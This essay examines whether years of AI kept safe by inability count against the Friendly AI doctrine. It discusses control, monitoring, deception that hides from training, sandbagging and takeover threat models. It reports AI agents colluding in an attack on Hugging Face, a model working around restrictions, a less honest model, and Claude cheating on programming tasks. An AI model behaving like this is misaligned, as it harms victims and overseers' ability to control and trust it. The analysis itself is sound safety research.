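In November four outside organisations signed agreements to assess OpenAI's models and safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed this but said it fell short of Altman's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo Research will have six people working inside the company for four months to assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have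 not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The first three claims are about dispositions. The fourth, that a model could not plan against its developers without leaving traces they could read, is an inability claim. It also supports the other three, because if a model can reason invisibly, its clean record in testing and internal use may only mean that nobody saw what it was doing.

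### Limits on capability by agreement

Late in 2026, OpenAI proposed a way to deliberately keep AI systems unable to do some things. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, says that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. The test at the first limit would be how well people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

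Altman and Brockman argue that humans could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

The proposal needs a measure of capability that applies to every company. OpenAI favours combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. According to InfoCom, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness is serious because scaffolding and longer reasoning can make a model dangerous when it was previously too weak to be, without changing its perplexity. Outsiders also cannot check the figures OpenAI has published, and the company has left open who would enforce the limits.

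## Whether the doctrine applied to systems too weak to do harm

OpenAI's proposed limits would impose no requirements on a model that stayed below the first limit. The Friendly AI doctrine may also apply only above some level of ability. If so, developers who relied on inability arguments from 2023 to 2025 were not going against it.

On one interpretation, the threshold reading, the doctrine is that if a system could defeat humanity, people are safe only if its goals are right. If a sound argument shows that a system could not defeat humanity, the doctrine doesn't apply to it, so the system's safety neither confirms nor refutes the doctrine.

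On the design-rule reading, the doctrine is a rule for how to build any AI that pursues goals, starting with the first one. A system that is harmless only because it is weak already violates the doctrine.

### What the 2001 book required of weak systems

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky considered whether people could make AIs friendly by treating them well. He argued that any intelligent agent has a reason not to anger those who can help or hurt it, whether it wants to benefit people, build a 200-foot cheesecake or exterminate humanity. He expected this self-interest to keep AIs cooperative as long as they stayed close to human intelligence and lacked the physical ability to try to wipe humanity out. Beyond that point, people would need an AI that stayed friendly even when friendliness no longer served its interests, and programmers would have to build that friendliness in.

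This passage fits the threshold reading well, but it is not an inability argument, because a cooperative AI of this kind has to understand its situation and care about what people might do to it. The passage also concerns attacks on humanity as a whole. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were presumably far from able to wipe out humanity, and self-interest did not stop them from attacking a company.

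Elsewhere in the book, Yudkowsky listed the stages at which an AI needs particular features:

- Once an AI can resist changes to its goals, or can form the idea that it should protect them, it must already treat those goals as uncertain and its programmers' statements as evidence about them.
- Once it can have a philosophical crisis that would do damage, it must be able to recognise that the causes of its goals, and not only the goals themselves, might be mistaken.
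- Once it has any real general intelligence, it needs a tested understanding of the principles behind its moral judgements.

An AI might reach the first of these stages long before it could overpower anyone. On this account, there are several thresholds, and some require much less power than defeating humanity would.

Yudkowsky asked less of some builders than of others. He thought that no commercial system was likely to threaten humanity, "certainly not as of April 2001", and that a very cautious morality might spoil a simple tool, since a company would not want its data-mining program to argue with the chief executive about layoffs. If a company seriously expected its project to surpass human intelligence one day, he advised it to add each structural feature one step before the AI needed it. For the moral content, it could settle for the tenth that provides nine-tenths of the benefit. The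 main aim was to let later programmers build on the system without starting again.

This advice makes little sense if the doctrine is read as a strict design rule, because it lets a weak commercial system fall short of full Friendliness. But it doesn't let a company ignore Friendliness until its system becomes dangerous.

Yudkowsky's discussion of Eurisko, Lenat's self-altering program, supports both readings. He thought Lenat had taken a real but tiny risk by switching it on. The only safeguard was that Eurisko could not improve itself into a superintelligence, and nothing in its design would have guided it if it had become one. Yudkowsky was criticizing the design even though the program was harmless.

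Yudkowsky also compared Eurisko with the first atomic bomb. Before the test, physicists seriously considered the possibility that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, although they allegedly put the chance at only three in a million. They later published calculations showing that this was impossible. Yudkowsky was disturbed that, as far as he knew, nobody had regarded Eurisko as a risk at all.

The physicists' calculation was in effect an inability argument, since it showed that the bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, whatever anyone intended. Part of Yudkowsky's complaint, then, was that nobody had made such an argument for Eurisko. Making one would have answered that part of his complaint, but not his objection to the design.

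### Preparing before the threshold

Yudkowsky doubted that builders would know when an AI was about to become dangerous. In his account, when an AI can start improving itself rapidly depends on its computing power and its skill at rewriting its own code, not on how much work the builders have done on its goals. He added that the longer people take to develop AI, the more computing power they will have, so a less intelligent system could start improving itself rapidly.

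He suggested that if the builders fell behind, they could ask the AI to delay its own improvement while they caught up, though he said he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during such a delay. Asking would work only with an AI that already shared its builders' aims, so it could not replace the work on goals.

Yudkowsky (2008) returned to this problem in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he rejected the argument that nobody needs to worry about Friendly AI because nobody has yet built an AI. He thought the danger might arrive without much warning, and that the methods for making an AI Friendly would take years to develop.

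If this work takes five years and tests can show a dangerous level of ability one year before it arrives, builders who wait for the tests will be four years late. They have to start while tests still show that their systems are harmless.

A threshold rule with a long preparation time therefore requires much the same work as a design rule. The two still differ for a system that its builder does not plan to develop further. A threshold rule requires nothing from the maker of a translation program that will always be small, whereas a strict design rule would apply to the program if it pursued goals at all.

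Even a perfect inability argument covers only the system it describes, and the chapter also explains why one developer's harmless system doesn't remove the danger from others. Yudkowsky considered building AIs that choose not to increase their abilities past a fixed point. He argued that such AIs make no difference to the outcome if they can neither defeat more powerful ones nor prevent people from building them. Someone would eventually build a more powerful AI, just as someone who keeps dealing cards from a deck eventually deals the ace of clubs.

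### Absolute power as an engineering assumption

The design rule is clearest in the same chapter. Yudkowsky compared a superintelligence's advantage over people to people's advantage over wolves. A wolf cannot understand how a gun works or what kind of effort goes into making one, and a superintelligence's abilities might likewise seem like magic to people. He did not claim to know what those abilities would be, but he called absolute power "a conservative engineering assumption" because assuming it exposes faults in a design. If an AI would hurt people "given magic", its design is wrong even if it never gets that power.

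He applied the same reasoning to self-modification. He wrote that a solution is broken if it depends on an AI being unable to modify itself, and that it "will still be broken even if the AI never does modify itself". So a designer cannot defend the design by saying that the AI is unable to modify itself, even if that is true.

The 2001 book had already made a version of this argument using an analogy to bridges. A minivan can cross a bridge built for tanks, but a tank can't safely cross one built for minivans. Likewise, an AI that stays Friendly when it has advanced nanotechnology will probably be Friendly when it runs a city's traffic lights, but perhaps not the other way round.

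Yudkowsky supported the choice of the harder case with a rough calculation. A traffic-control AI could affect a few million lives, while an AI with nanotechnology could affect billions. If there is a 0.1% chance of the powerful AI and six billion people are at stake, the expected loss is six million lives, about the same as if the traffic system killed everyone who depended on it. He didn't think such arithmetic should settle every decision, but he thought it showed that builders should prepare for the powerful AI.

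This argument is about where to spend effort, and it doesn't make the traffic system any more dangerous. Yudkowsky also recognised that assumptions can be so conservative that they make the problem impossible to solve, and he recommended overdesign especially when it takes little extra work. If it takes a lot, a builder who can show that a system is weak has some reason to do less. The 2001 advice to commercial developers reflects this, but the 2008 statement about absolute power has no such exception.

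### The omnipotence test

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, proposed a test in which an AI's builders imagine that it suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome just by choosing it. If this would lead to disaster, they should treat that as a bug, however unlikely the situation is.

His analogy was a rocket whose software would crash and destroy the engines if four planets lined up. Even if no such alignment was due for a century, NASA's engineers would conclude that the program handled some general case wrongly and would fix it, rather than declare the rocket safe.

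An AI can pass the test without using unlimited power well. If programmers plan to watch a system for unexpected gains in ability and pause it when they see one, they are assuming that they can react to any gain in time. Yudkowsky preferred an AI that detects any new ability its programmers haven't approved and pauses itself. Such an AI passes by stopping, so its builders don't first have to work out what a perfectly good being would do. But they do have to give it a reliable disposition to stop, and they can't rely on its weakness instead.

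Yudkowsky argued that guesses about what an advanced agent cannot do should not be "load-bearing premises of an agent's safety". He thought it would be hard to be extremely confident about the upper limit of such an agent's power. In a draft of the later chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) had described how civil engineers avoid a similar problem. They can promise that a bridge will carry at least 30 tons because they choose a design they understand and add a safety margin, so they never have to predict what an arbitrary structure will carry.

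An inability argument is harder to make than the engineers' promise because the developer has to establish the most a system can do, while the engineers only have to establish a minimum. The system is also a product of training, and nobody designed it to make that maximum easy to calculate.

Yudkowsky still called measuring ability "a reasonable project", useful for setting up a second line of defence around an AI already designed to be safe.

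In a discussion on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a commenter asked whether a system made of many parts should remain safe even if one part became omniscient and the others did not. The commenter thought this would be nice to have but ambitious, and found the argument for it weak when builders could say "relatively precisely" how large a gap between the parts was safe. The reply was that the AI should detect when one part gets too far ahead, then limit that part or shut down.

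The same dispute arises over inability. If a developer knows where danger begins and can show that its model is far below that point, the omnipotence test only adds protection in case the developer is wrong. That protection matters little for a model as weak as GPT-2, but much more for a model near a capability threshold, where a small error in the tests could change the conclusion.

Yudkowsky also limited the test to advanced AI and to agents "meant to act in the rich real world", and his 2001 definition of Friendly AI had a similar limit. So even the design rule doesn't apply to every program. It fits today's agents, which browse the web and write software, much better than a program that only sorts mail.

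### A weak model with bad goals

Suppose a researcher trains a language model about as capable as GPT-2 to pursue human extinction, as far as such a model can pursue anything. When the researcher asks it for a plan, it writes a few muddled paragraphs about volcanoes.

On the threshold reading, the doctrine doesn't yet apply because nobody is in danger. That seems right for this model. But if the researcher builds a slightly better version each month with the same goal, the doctrine still won't apply until a version becomes dangerous. Without a rule about preparing in advance, such as Yudkowsky's "one step" advice, the researcher would have no reason to change the goal before it was too late.

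On the design-rule reading, the model is faulty from the start. This also seems right, since nobody should want to develop a system with that goal any further. But the model isn't dangerous, because the fault doesn't put anyone at risk.

How much bad goals in a weak system matter depends on what the researcher does next. In the seed AI that Yudkowsky had in mind, the mature system will defend the bad goals it had when young. The companies that make language models mostly replace each model with a new one, so a weak model's goals need not survive, though the training method often does. If an ordinary training method gave a weak model bad goals, that would be a warning about every later model trained the same way. If the researcher planted the goal deliberately, deleting the model solves the problem.

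The case for the design rule is stronger when the weak model's goals look harmless. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learns to value smiling human faces. While it is weak, it can produce them only by doing what people want, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces, which also satisfy its goal. Someone looking only at what the weak system can do would miss this flaw, but a builder who asks what it would do with unlimited power might notice it in time.

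It is hard to tell what a trained language model would do if it were omnipotent. Nobody can give the model unlimited power and watch, and it has no written goal to read. For a model like GPT-2, which mostly continues whatever text it receives, there may be no fact about what it would do. A developer can use the test to reject a model whose maker planted a terrible goal, but not to certify an ordinary one.

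The texts support the threshold reading as an account of when people are in danger, and the design-rule reading as advice on what to build. In 2024 a company could therefore have had a sound inability argument for a model that would have failed the omnipotence test. The company would have been right that the model was safe to release, but it would also have been following a method that Yudkowsky thought would fail later, and the inability argument did not address that problem.

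### What comes after inability

Clymer and colleagues predicted that as systems improve, developers will move from inability arguments through control and trustworthiness to deference. They thought the later arguments would probably need advances in research. Starting with inability fits the threshold reading, because inability holds only while systems are weak.

At its end, it resembles Yudkowsky's ideal in the 2001 book, an AI whose moral philosophy people would be more inclined to trust than that of its programmers. Deference to an honest and wise adviser is close to that ideal.

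In Yudkowsky's scheme, builders finish the work on goals while systems are still too weak to do harm, so safety never depends mainly on restraints. Clymer and colleagues instead expected a period when systems are dangerous but restraints are enough. Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution in case such a period had begun.

An engineering example in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter followed the order Clymer and colleagues predicted, though he used it for another purpose. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become able to sustain a chain reaction between the 56th and 57th layers. Until then it was too small. After the 57th layer, only the control rods prevented a chain reaction, and the physicist in charge that night locked them in place before going home.

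Unlike a nuclear pile, an AI might try to get around its controls. "No system is secure that searches for ways to defeat its own security," Yudkowsky wrote in the same chapter. Control can still work for a system that searches badly, so the middle period lasts as long as systems are dangerous but unable to defeat their restraints. If an AI went from harmless to superintelligent within hours, as he thought likely in 2001, there would be almost no such period. With gradual progress, it might last for years. In 2008 he still expected sudden jumps, but he said a strategy should not fail catastrophically if they never came.

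### Saying "not yet" for ever

The threshold reading may seem to make the doctrine untestable, because whenever a system turns out to be safe without good goals, a supporter can say that it was not powerful enough yet.

One reply is that "not yet" has a definite meaning when someone states the threshold in advance. Developers have done this and have announced when their models crossed some of the thresholds, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Clymer and colleagues suggested ways to make such claims expire. A safety case would cover a fixed period, and extending it would require a new assessment. Auditors would keep checking the case and withdraw approval if new evidence undermined it. Independent experts would also write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that auditors wouldn't hear only the developer's argument.

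These measures work for inability arguments, but they only partly answer the objection to the doctrine. The companies' thresholds mostly concern particular harms, such as helping a novice make a weapon. A supporter of the doctrine could accept that a model had crossed all of them and still deny that it could defeat humanity. To avoid saying "not yet" forever, the supporter has to name a level of ability that people could observe before a disaster.

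The first stage in the 2001 book is one possible threshold for applying the doctrine. It is the point at which an AI can resist changes to its goals or see a reason to protect them, and evaluators can test for both. A supporter who accepted this threshold would have to say that the doctrine applies to any system that passes those tests, even one far too weak to take over the world.

A threshold stated in advance can still be set too high. Yudkowsky used Fermi's pile to show that a slight change in an underlying quantity can sharply change a system's behaviour. If each self-improvement leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average, the chain dies out after about 1,700 (1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994) ≈ 1,667). At 1.0006, it can grow without limit. The last harmless system and the first dangerous one might therefore look almost identical in tests. Fermi's theory predicted which layer of the pile would make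 the reaction self-sustaining. AI developers have no comparable theory, so they have to set their thresholds well below the level they fear and test often.

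## Whether years of safety by inability count against the doctrine

A critic of the Friendly AI doctrine could argue that the years from 2023 to 2025 already count against it:

1. Companies released capable and useful AI systems to a very large number of people.
2. No catastrophe followed.
3. The systems were safe mainly because they were unable to cause a catastrophe.
4. So safety does not have to come from an AI's goals.

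### What the quiet years show

The argument is interesting because the systems were useful. Nobody needs a theory to explain why a useless machine is harmless. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute joked that anyone who only wants an object that does nothing dangerous could try a sponge. People paid for language models to write software and draft documents, yet the models of 2023 and 2024 apparently could not guide a beginner through making a weapon.

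No catastrophe followed, if a catastrophe means something like thousands of deaths, but a few years without one are weak evidence on their own. If each year carried the same independent chance of catastrophe, three years without one would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly chance as high as 63%, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. Hardly anyone thinks the risk was that high, but the reasons for thinking it was lower come from tests of what the models could do. The record also could not include a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to observe it.

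It is harder to say whether inability kept people safe, because a developer's argument for safety may not match the actual cause. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched rests on inability, but the imaginary model it describes was also trained to be harmless and honest, and an AI assistant reports suspected misuse to staff. Real products had similar layers, so inability, good dispositions and restraints were all present at once.

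Published models help to separate the effect of inability from that of refusals and monitoring, since a developer can rely on neither safeguard once anyone can download the weights. Developers published many models in these years, and no catastrophe followed. This suggests that inability was enough to prevent one with those models. It is weaker evidence about the strongest systems, which companies mostly kept on their own servers.

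The models' dispositions still mattered in other ways. Refusals presumably stopped some people from getting help with fraud or harassment. Training to follow instructions made the models worth using, since few customers would pay for one that ignored their requests. So even if dispositions do not explain the absence of a catastrophe, they are part of why companies could release useful systems widely.

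The claim about inability also stops holding during the period. From May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its best model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and it relied on classifiers instead.

Finally, the conclusion that safety does not have to come from goals is true but trivial, since a pocket calculator is safe without having any. To contradict the doctrine, the critic needs an example of a system that could have caused a catastrophe but stayed safe without good goals. If the inability arguments were sound, none of the systems they covered could have caused one.

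### Two claims and one set of facts

Some numbers show what the quiet years can and cannot change. Suppose a reader gives the doctrine a 50% chance of being true, and takes it to mean that a system able to cause a catastrophe is safe only if its goals are good. Weak systems would be equally harmless whether that is true or false. If the reader thinks the quiet years had a 70% chance of happening in either case, the updated belief is

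(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.5

The 70% makes no difference, because any figure that is the same in both cases cancels out.

Now take a different claim, that no long period of useful but weak AI would come before dangerous AI. Call this the early-danger claim. Several years of useful, weak systems are much less likely if it is true. If the reader puts the chance at 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false, a 50% belief becomes

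(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

A reader who started out 90% sure of the early-danger claim would still be about 69% sure.

The two claims can also affect each other. Someone might believe the doctrine partly because they expect danger to come early, leaving no time to develop good restraints. Suppose they think the doctrine is 80% likely if danger comes early and 40% likely if it doesn't. If quiet years lower their belief in early danger from 50% to 20%, their belief in the doctrine falls from 60% to 48%. The quiet years count against the doctrine for this person only because they link it to the speed of AI progress. Someone who thinks good goals are equally necessary at any speed has no reason to change their mind.

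Yudkowsky may never have held the early-danger claim in this form. In 2001 he thought a seed AI might advance very fast, but he also expected harmless commercial AI to exist alongside seed AI projects. Commenters on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a reassessment of his list, disagreed about this. One said they would have made bad predictions by deferring to MIRI's writing, which they took to describe a seed AI that improves itself in days or months before anything comparable exists. Another replied that Yudkowsky was openly undecided about speed in his 2008 chapter and mainly stressed being ready for the fastest plausible case.

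The quiet years are also weak evidence against a sudden jump later on. AI might improve gradually for a decade and then become far more capable within a month. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes such a jump, in which better training data for general skills takes systems from autonomous research to superintelligence after a period of predictable progress. The early-danger claim would then be false, but people would still have little warning before the jump.

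### The 2008 debate on speed

Yudkowsky argued about speed with the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished the exchange as a book. They used "foom" to mean a generally intelligent AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which asks investors to fund a set of tools that are good at improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can "take over the world". Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to this plan in real life. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team gave the public its first look at a computer mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

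Hanson doubted that Engelbart had merely missed a few key ideas. He thought that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart little, because a good tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to do what no small team of toolmakers had done.

Yudkowsky emphasized what he called recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next improvement. He thought recursivity, together with early wins making later wins easier, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

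Hanson and Yudkowsky were not arguing about whether an AI's goals matter. When Hanson used "friendliness" to mean whether the winner of a race would dominate everyone else, Yudkowsky objected that he himself used the word for an AI's ultimate values and its behaviour, so a mind far more powerful than any other could still be Friendly. After Hanson reworded his post, Yudkowsky agreed that the factors on Hanson's list, such as how easily competitors learn from one another, help determine how much and how soon people need to worry about Friendliness.

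From 2023 to 2025, several companies improved their models in parallel, and none used a private breakthrough to leave the rest behind. In that respect, the period fits Hanson's picture better than Yudkowsky's. But Yudkowsky's argument was about AI that does much of the work of improving AI, and the models of those years did only a little of it. The period is therefore weak evidence about how AI would develop if people no longer did most of the research.

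### Why a safe, weak system is not a solution

In the MIRI list, Yudkowsky sharpened his 2008 argument that one developer's harmless AI does not remove the danger from other developers' AI. He wrote that nobody can build a very weak system and "declare victory". He guessed that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too.

Yudkowsky used the term "pivotal act" for an act powerful enough to stop competitors from building a dangerous AI. His deliberately exaggerated example was an AI that destroys all the specialised chips that AI runs on. He argued that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act, because an AI that can change the world so drastically is powerful enough to be dangerous. By this standard the commercial success of chatbots is irrelevant, because they did nothing to stop a competitor from building something worse.

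He also argued that lessons from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones. Developers have to train an AI where its mistakes don't kill anyone, and then need its good behaviour to survive the move to conditions where mistakes could. He accepted that they can first gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but argued that the first attempt at a dangerous level, which he called the first critical try, has to work because nobody gets a second one.

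Some problems, such as an AI behaving well only to deceive the people who train it, may not appear while AIs are still too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky reasoned that if deception is about the median problem in order of appearance, around half the problems of superintelligence will appear only after deception does. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early in the laboratory, but they would have to predict all of them, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still work when the problems arise naturally.

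A real opportunity for an AI to overpower its makers is harder to reproduce. An AI seriously considers overpowering them only when it expects to succeed, and Yudkowsky thought that training against an imitation of that situation would produce patches that a superintelligence would break through.

If he is right, three quiet years are what people should expect before the first critical try. Those years are therefore evidence neither against his view nor for it.

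### Christiano's reply

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered the list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity and that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he argued that they can learn useful things before then. Researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures, standards they had not yet met for understanding what happens inside a model, and open theoretical questions. He expected them to make progress on these by trial and error, as in other fields.

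Christiano also expected smaller steps between systems. He thought AI would get better at improving AI gradually, by doing research much as people do, and saw no particular level at which an AI becomes "smart enough to improve itself". Developers would keep training their systems as the systems became more intelligent, so their methods would never have to work across one drastic leap. He argued that researchers can study deception before it becomes deadly. If they solve it, they can go on to study the problems it hides, and if they don't, those problems hardly matter.

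Weak systems could also help with alignment research. Christiano thought AI could suggest research ideas, spot their flaws and propose changes well before it could double the pace of AI research. He thought an AI that could double that pace could also greatly speed up alignment research. He did not think any single act had to be pivotal, because aligned systems could reduce the danger through many contributions, including convincing demonstrations of how risky an unaligned AI would be.

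Christiano did not think a safe period would be reassuring in itself. Before the period that the doctrine's critic relies on, he wrote that developers would probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so that "reality won't 'force us' to solve alignment until it's too late". Yudkowsky's argument also allows for useful systems to come before a solution. The two disagreed about how different the first dangerous systems would be from earlier ones and how much the earlier ones would teach.

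### Before and after

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a book for a general audience, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, restates the first critical try as the move from Before, when an AI cannot kill everyone or resist correction, to After, when it can. Any alignment method has to work After, but developers can test it only Before.

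Their example is a country that is considering a man named Bob for dictator and tries him out as the mock dictator of a town. He behaves well, but the townspeople are watching him and could still beat him up and deny him the job, so his good behaviour doesn't show what he would do if he controlled an army.

They also use the history of physics to show how good evidence can mislead. Newton's theory of motion made excellent predictions for centuries. Someone who relied on it to send a spacecraft to another star at close to the speed of light would still fail, and the only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as Mercury's orbit differing slightly from the theory's predictions.

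Critics replied that the gap between Before and After doesn't have to be wide. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* calls the two-period view "anti empirical" because apparently no evidence from Before could change its supporters' minds. It argues that if AI advances continuously, people will have more than one chance to get alignment right, and will see more accidents and harm long before any system can wipe out humanity. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* also complains that the book offers no theory that data could refute. A commenter on the first essay granted that the two periods differ but said they might be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine that works in America usually works in Australia.

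The complaint about evidence is partly fair. If a claim fits every possible observation Before, those observations cannot support it, so anyone who is nearly certain of disaster needs other grounds. But this does not make the claim false. Repeatedly lifting one ton with a rope does not test whether the rope will snap under ten tons.

People can observe how well training carries over from one model to the next. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, as its commenters quote it, argues that methods that worked on GPT-3 never had to carry over directly to GPT-5.4. They only had to carry over from the model just before it, and the sharp gain in ability that Yudkowsky expected had not come by 2026. The results of these small steps are mixed so far. OpenAI's more persistent model worked around restrictions that had stopped earlier models, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor. OpenAI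 caught both changes, and neither was a catastrophe. But both came from ordinary steps between models, which suggests that gradual progress makes the problem easier without removing it.

A Lawfare review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares left open, one of which is what will happen before the first superhuman AI. The answer could matter a great deal. In the comments on *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to its case, one reader estimated that three years of work with near-human AI would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. This is one person's guess, but it shows that someone can take Yudkowsky's worry seriously and still think that a long period before superhuman AI changes the odds.

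Not everyone in the debate has moved towards expecting slow progress. In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, someone reported from a conversation with Christiano that he now gave slow progress only a 40% chance. He defines slow progress as world output doubling over four years before it first doubles within one year. If this second-hand report is right, the long period of weak AI did not convince even the best-known forecaster of such a period that later progress would be gradual.

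### Handing the work to AI

Some people hope AI can finish the work of giving AI good goals. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that developers need only build a system they can trust with research tasks that would take a person about a year. That system could build a successor that is trustworthy on two-year tasks, and so on. No generation would have to align anything much smarter than itself.

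The plan depends on how errors build up. If each generation has an independent 99% chance of passing on good goals, ten generations succeed about 90% of the time. At 95%, that falls to about 60%. According to the essay, though, partly aligned systems will tend to build better-aligned ones, so errors shrink instead of accumulating. A sceptic would mainly want to see this claim demonstrated.

Readers objected that the plan assumes what it needs to prove. One pointed out that Claude still cheated on programming tasks that take a person an hour, and that people can at least check code automatically, whereas it is much harder to check whether a change to an AI makes it more trustworthy. Yudkowsky and Soares raised a different objection in their book, which the essay quotes. They think a merely human-level AI could not solve the problem and one smart enough to solve it would already be too dangerous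 to trust.

In either case, the plan cannot rely on inability for long. The essay accepts that systems near the start of the chain might be able to take over, but argues that they wouldn't, because that would mean disobeying instructions on tasks much like those they trained on. This argument depends on the systems being trustworthy, so it requires the work on goals that the period of weak systems was supposed to allow time for.

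### Progress or postponement

Researchers used the period while models were weak to study goals. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes their use of "model organisms", models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods, values them because they let researchers try something, fail and try again. Yudkowsky thought this kind of early rehearsal of later problems would be hard. One example, the sandbagging contest at the UK's AI Security Institute, showed that researchers can recreate a problem they have foreseen and still miss it in a model they are examining, but it cannot show that they have foreseen every problem.

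Transformer also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, on methods that use weaker, trusted models to help people supervise stronger ones. He said the basic methods had worked better than he expected, but researchers had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped.

The most optimistic assessment, Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), says that AI has arguably passed the level at which human supervision alone can keep it safe, but that developers can still improve alignment. It says that perhaps the best news is that models had shown no very significant scheming or collusion, which lets developers use them to monitor one another. Four months later, OpenAI's agents worked together in the attack on Hugging Face, so the claim about collusion no longer holds. The claim about scheming may still hold, because the agents were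 not necessarily hiding a long-term plan.

*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that what researchers learn from current models will apply to stronger ones, so a safety method that shows no sign of working now probably won't work later. It also warns against expecting safety to take care of itself as companies put more resources into AI.

Much of the evidence about models' goals also depended on the models being weak. A commenter on the 2026 reassessment of Yudkowsky's list argued that Anthropic's methods for detecting bad goals rely substantially on its models being unable to hide them, and that this inability is becoming less certain. If so, the reassuring evidence about models' dispositions from 2023 to 2025 depended on an inability claim. Developers could trust what a model's behaviour suggested about its goals because the model could not have faked that behaviour, and they can trust it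 less as models improve.

In 2001, Yudkowsky advised adding each feature of a Friendly design one step before the AI needs it. Developers of frontier models did not meet this standard during the weak period. When OpenAI could no longer rely on inability during training, it turned mainly to restraints. Researchers made progress on goals, but too slowly to have an argument from goals ready when the inability arguments failed.

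Inability arguments may have contributed to the delay, because they let a company release a model without determining its goals. That was a reasonable way to decide about one model, but it gave the company no reason of its own to prepare for the next one, and Christiano had warned that the market would not provide one either.

### What a direct test would need

Evidence that bears directly on the doctrine has to come from a system that could cause serious harm, and testers would need to demonstrate that ability with the safeguards switched off. If the developer simply can't rule the ability out, as with Claude Opus 4, the system might still be safe only because it is unable to cause such harm.

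The system's goals would also have to be uncertain or known to be bad. If everyone already had good reason to trust them, the doctrine would predict a safe outcome. The system would then have to stay safe for a long time and through many real opportunities to do harm.

Testers would also need a way to tell what had kept people safe. The most useful evidence is what the system tries to do:

| What testers see | Likely explanation | Effect on the doctrine |
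|---|---|---|
| Many attempts at harm, all stopped | Restraints worked | Counts against it |
| No attempts, even when restraints look weak | Good goals, or a system that is waiting | Fits it, but only weakly |
| No attempts under tight restraints | Good goals, or fear of getting caught | Says little |
| An attempt that succeeds | Neither goals nor restraints were good enough | Counts in its favour |

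A better-behaved system gives less information about its restraints because it tests them less often. Even if the restraints stopped all of a hundred attempts to get past them, their failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Researchers could get more attempts by deliberately giving a capable model bad goals and confining it, but an accident with such a model could cause the harm they were trying to prevent.

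GPT-6 Astra comes closer to these conditions than any system of the weak period. OpenAI has said it reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and the company does not claim to be sure of its models' goals. But it was released only recently, and outsiders would also need to know how often its safeguards had stopped it from doing something harmful on its own initiative. The July breach by OpenAI's agents was early evidence against restraints, though the harm was limited and OpenAI has since strengthened its restraints.

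Even a good result with Astra would not show how a system that could defeat humanity would behave. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the King Lear problem, because Lear had to decide how much power to give each daughter by watching how they behaved while he still held power. Developers might try to get around this by making a weaker AI believe it could take over, but Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI people can fool this way differs from one that sees a real opportunity.

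If the restraints failed on a system able to defeat humanity, there might be nobody left to record the result. A developer could still run the test at lower stakes, with systems able to do serious but recoverable damage, and say beforehand which results would count against restraints and which against the doctrine.
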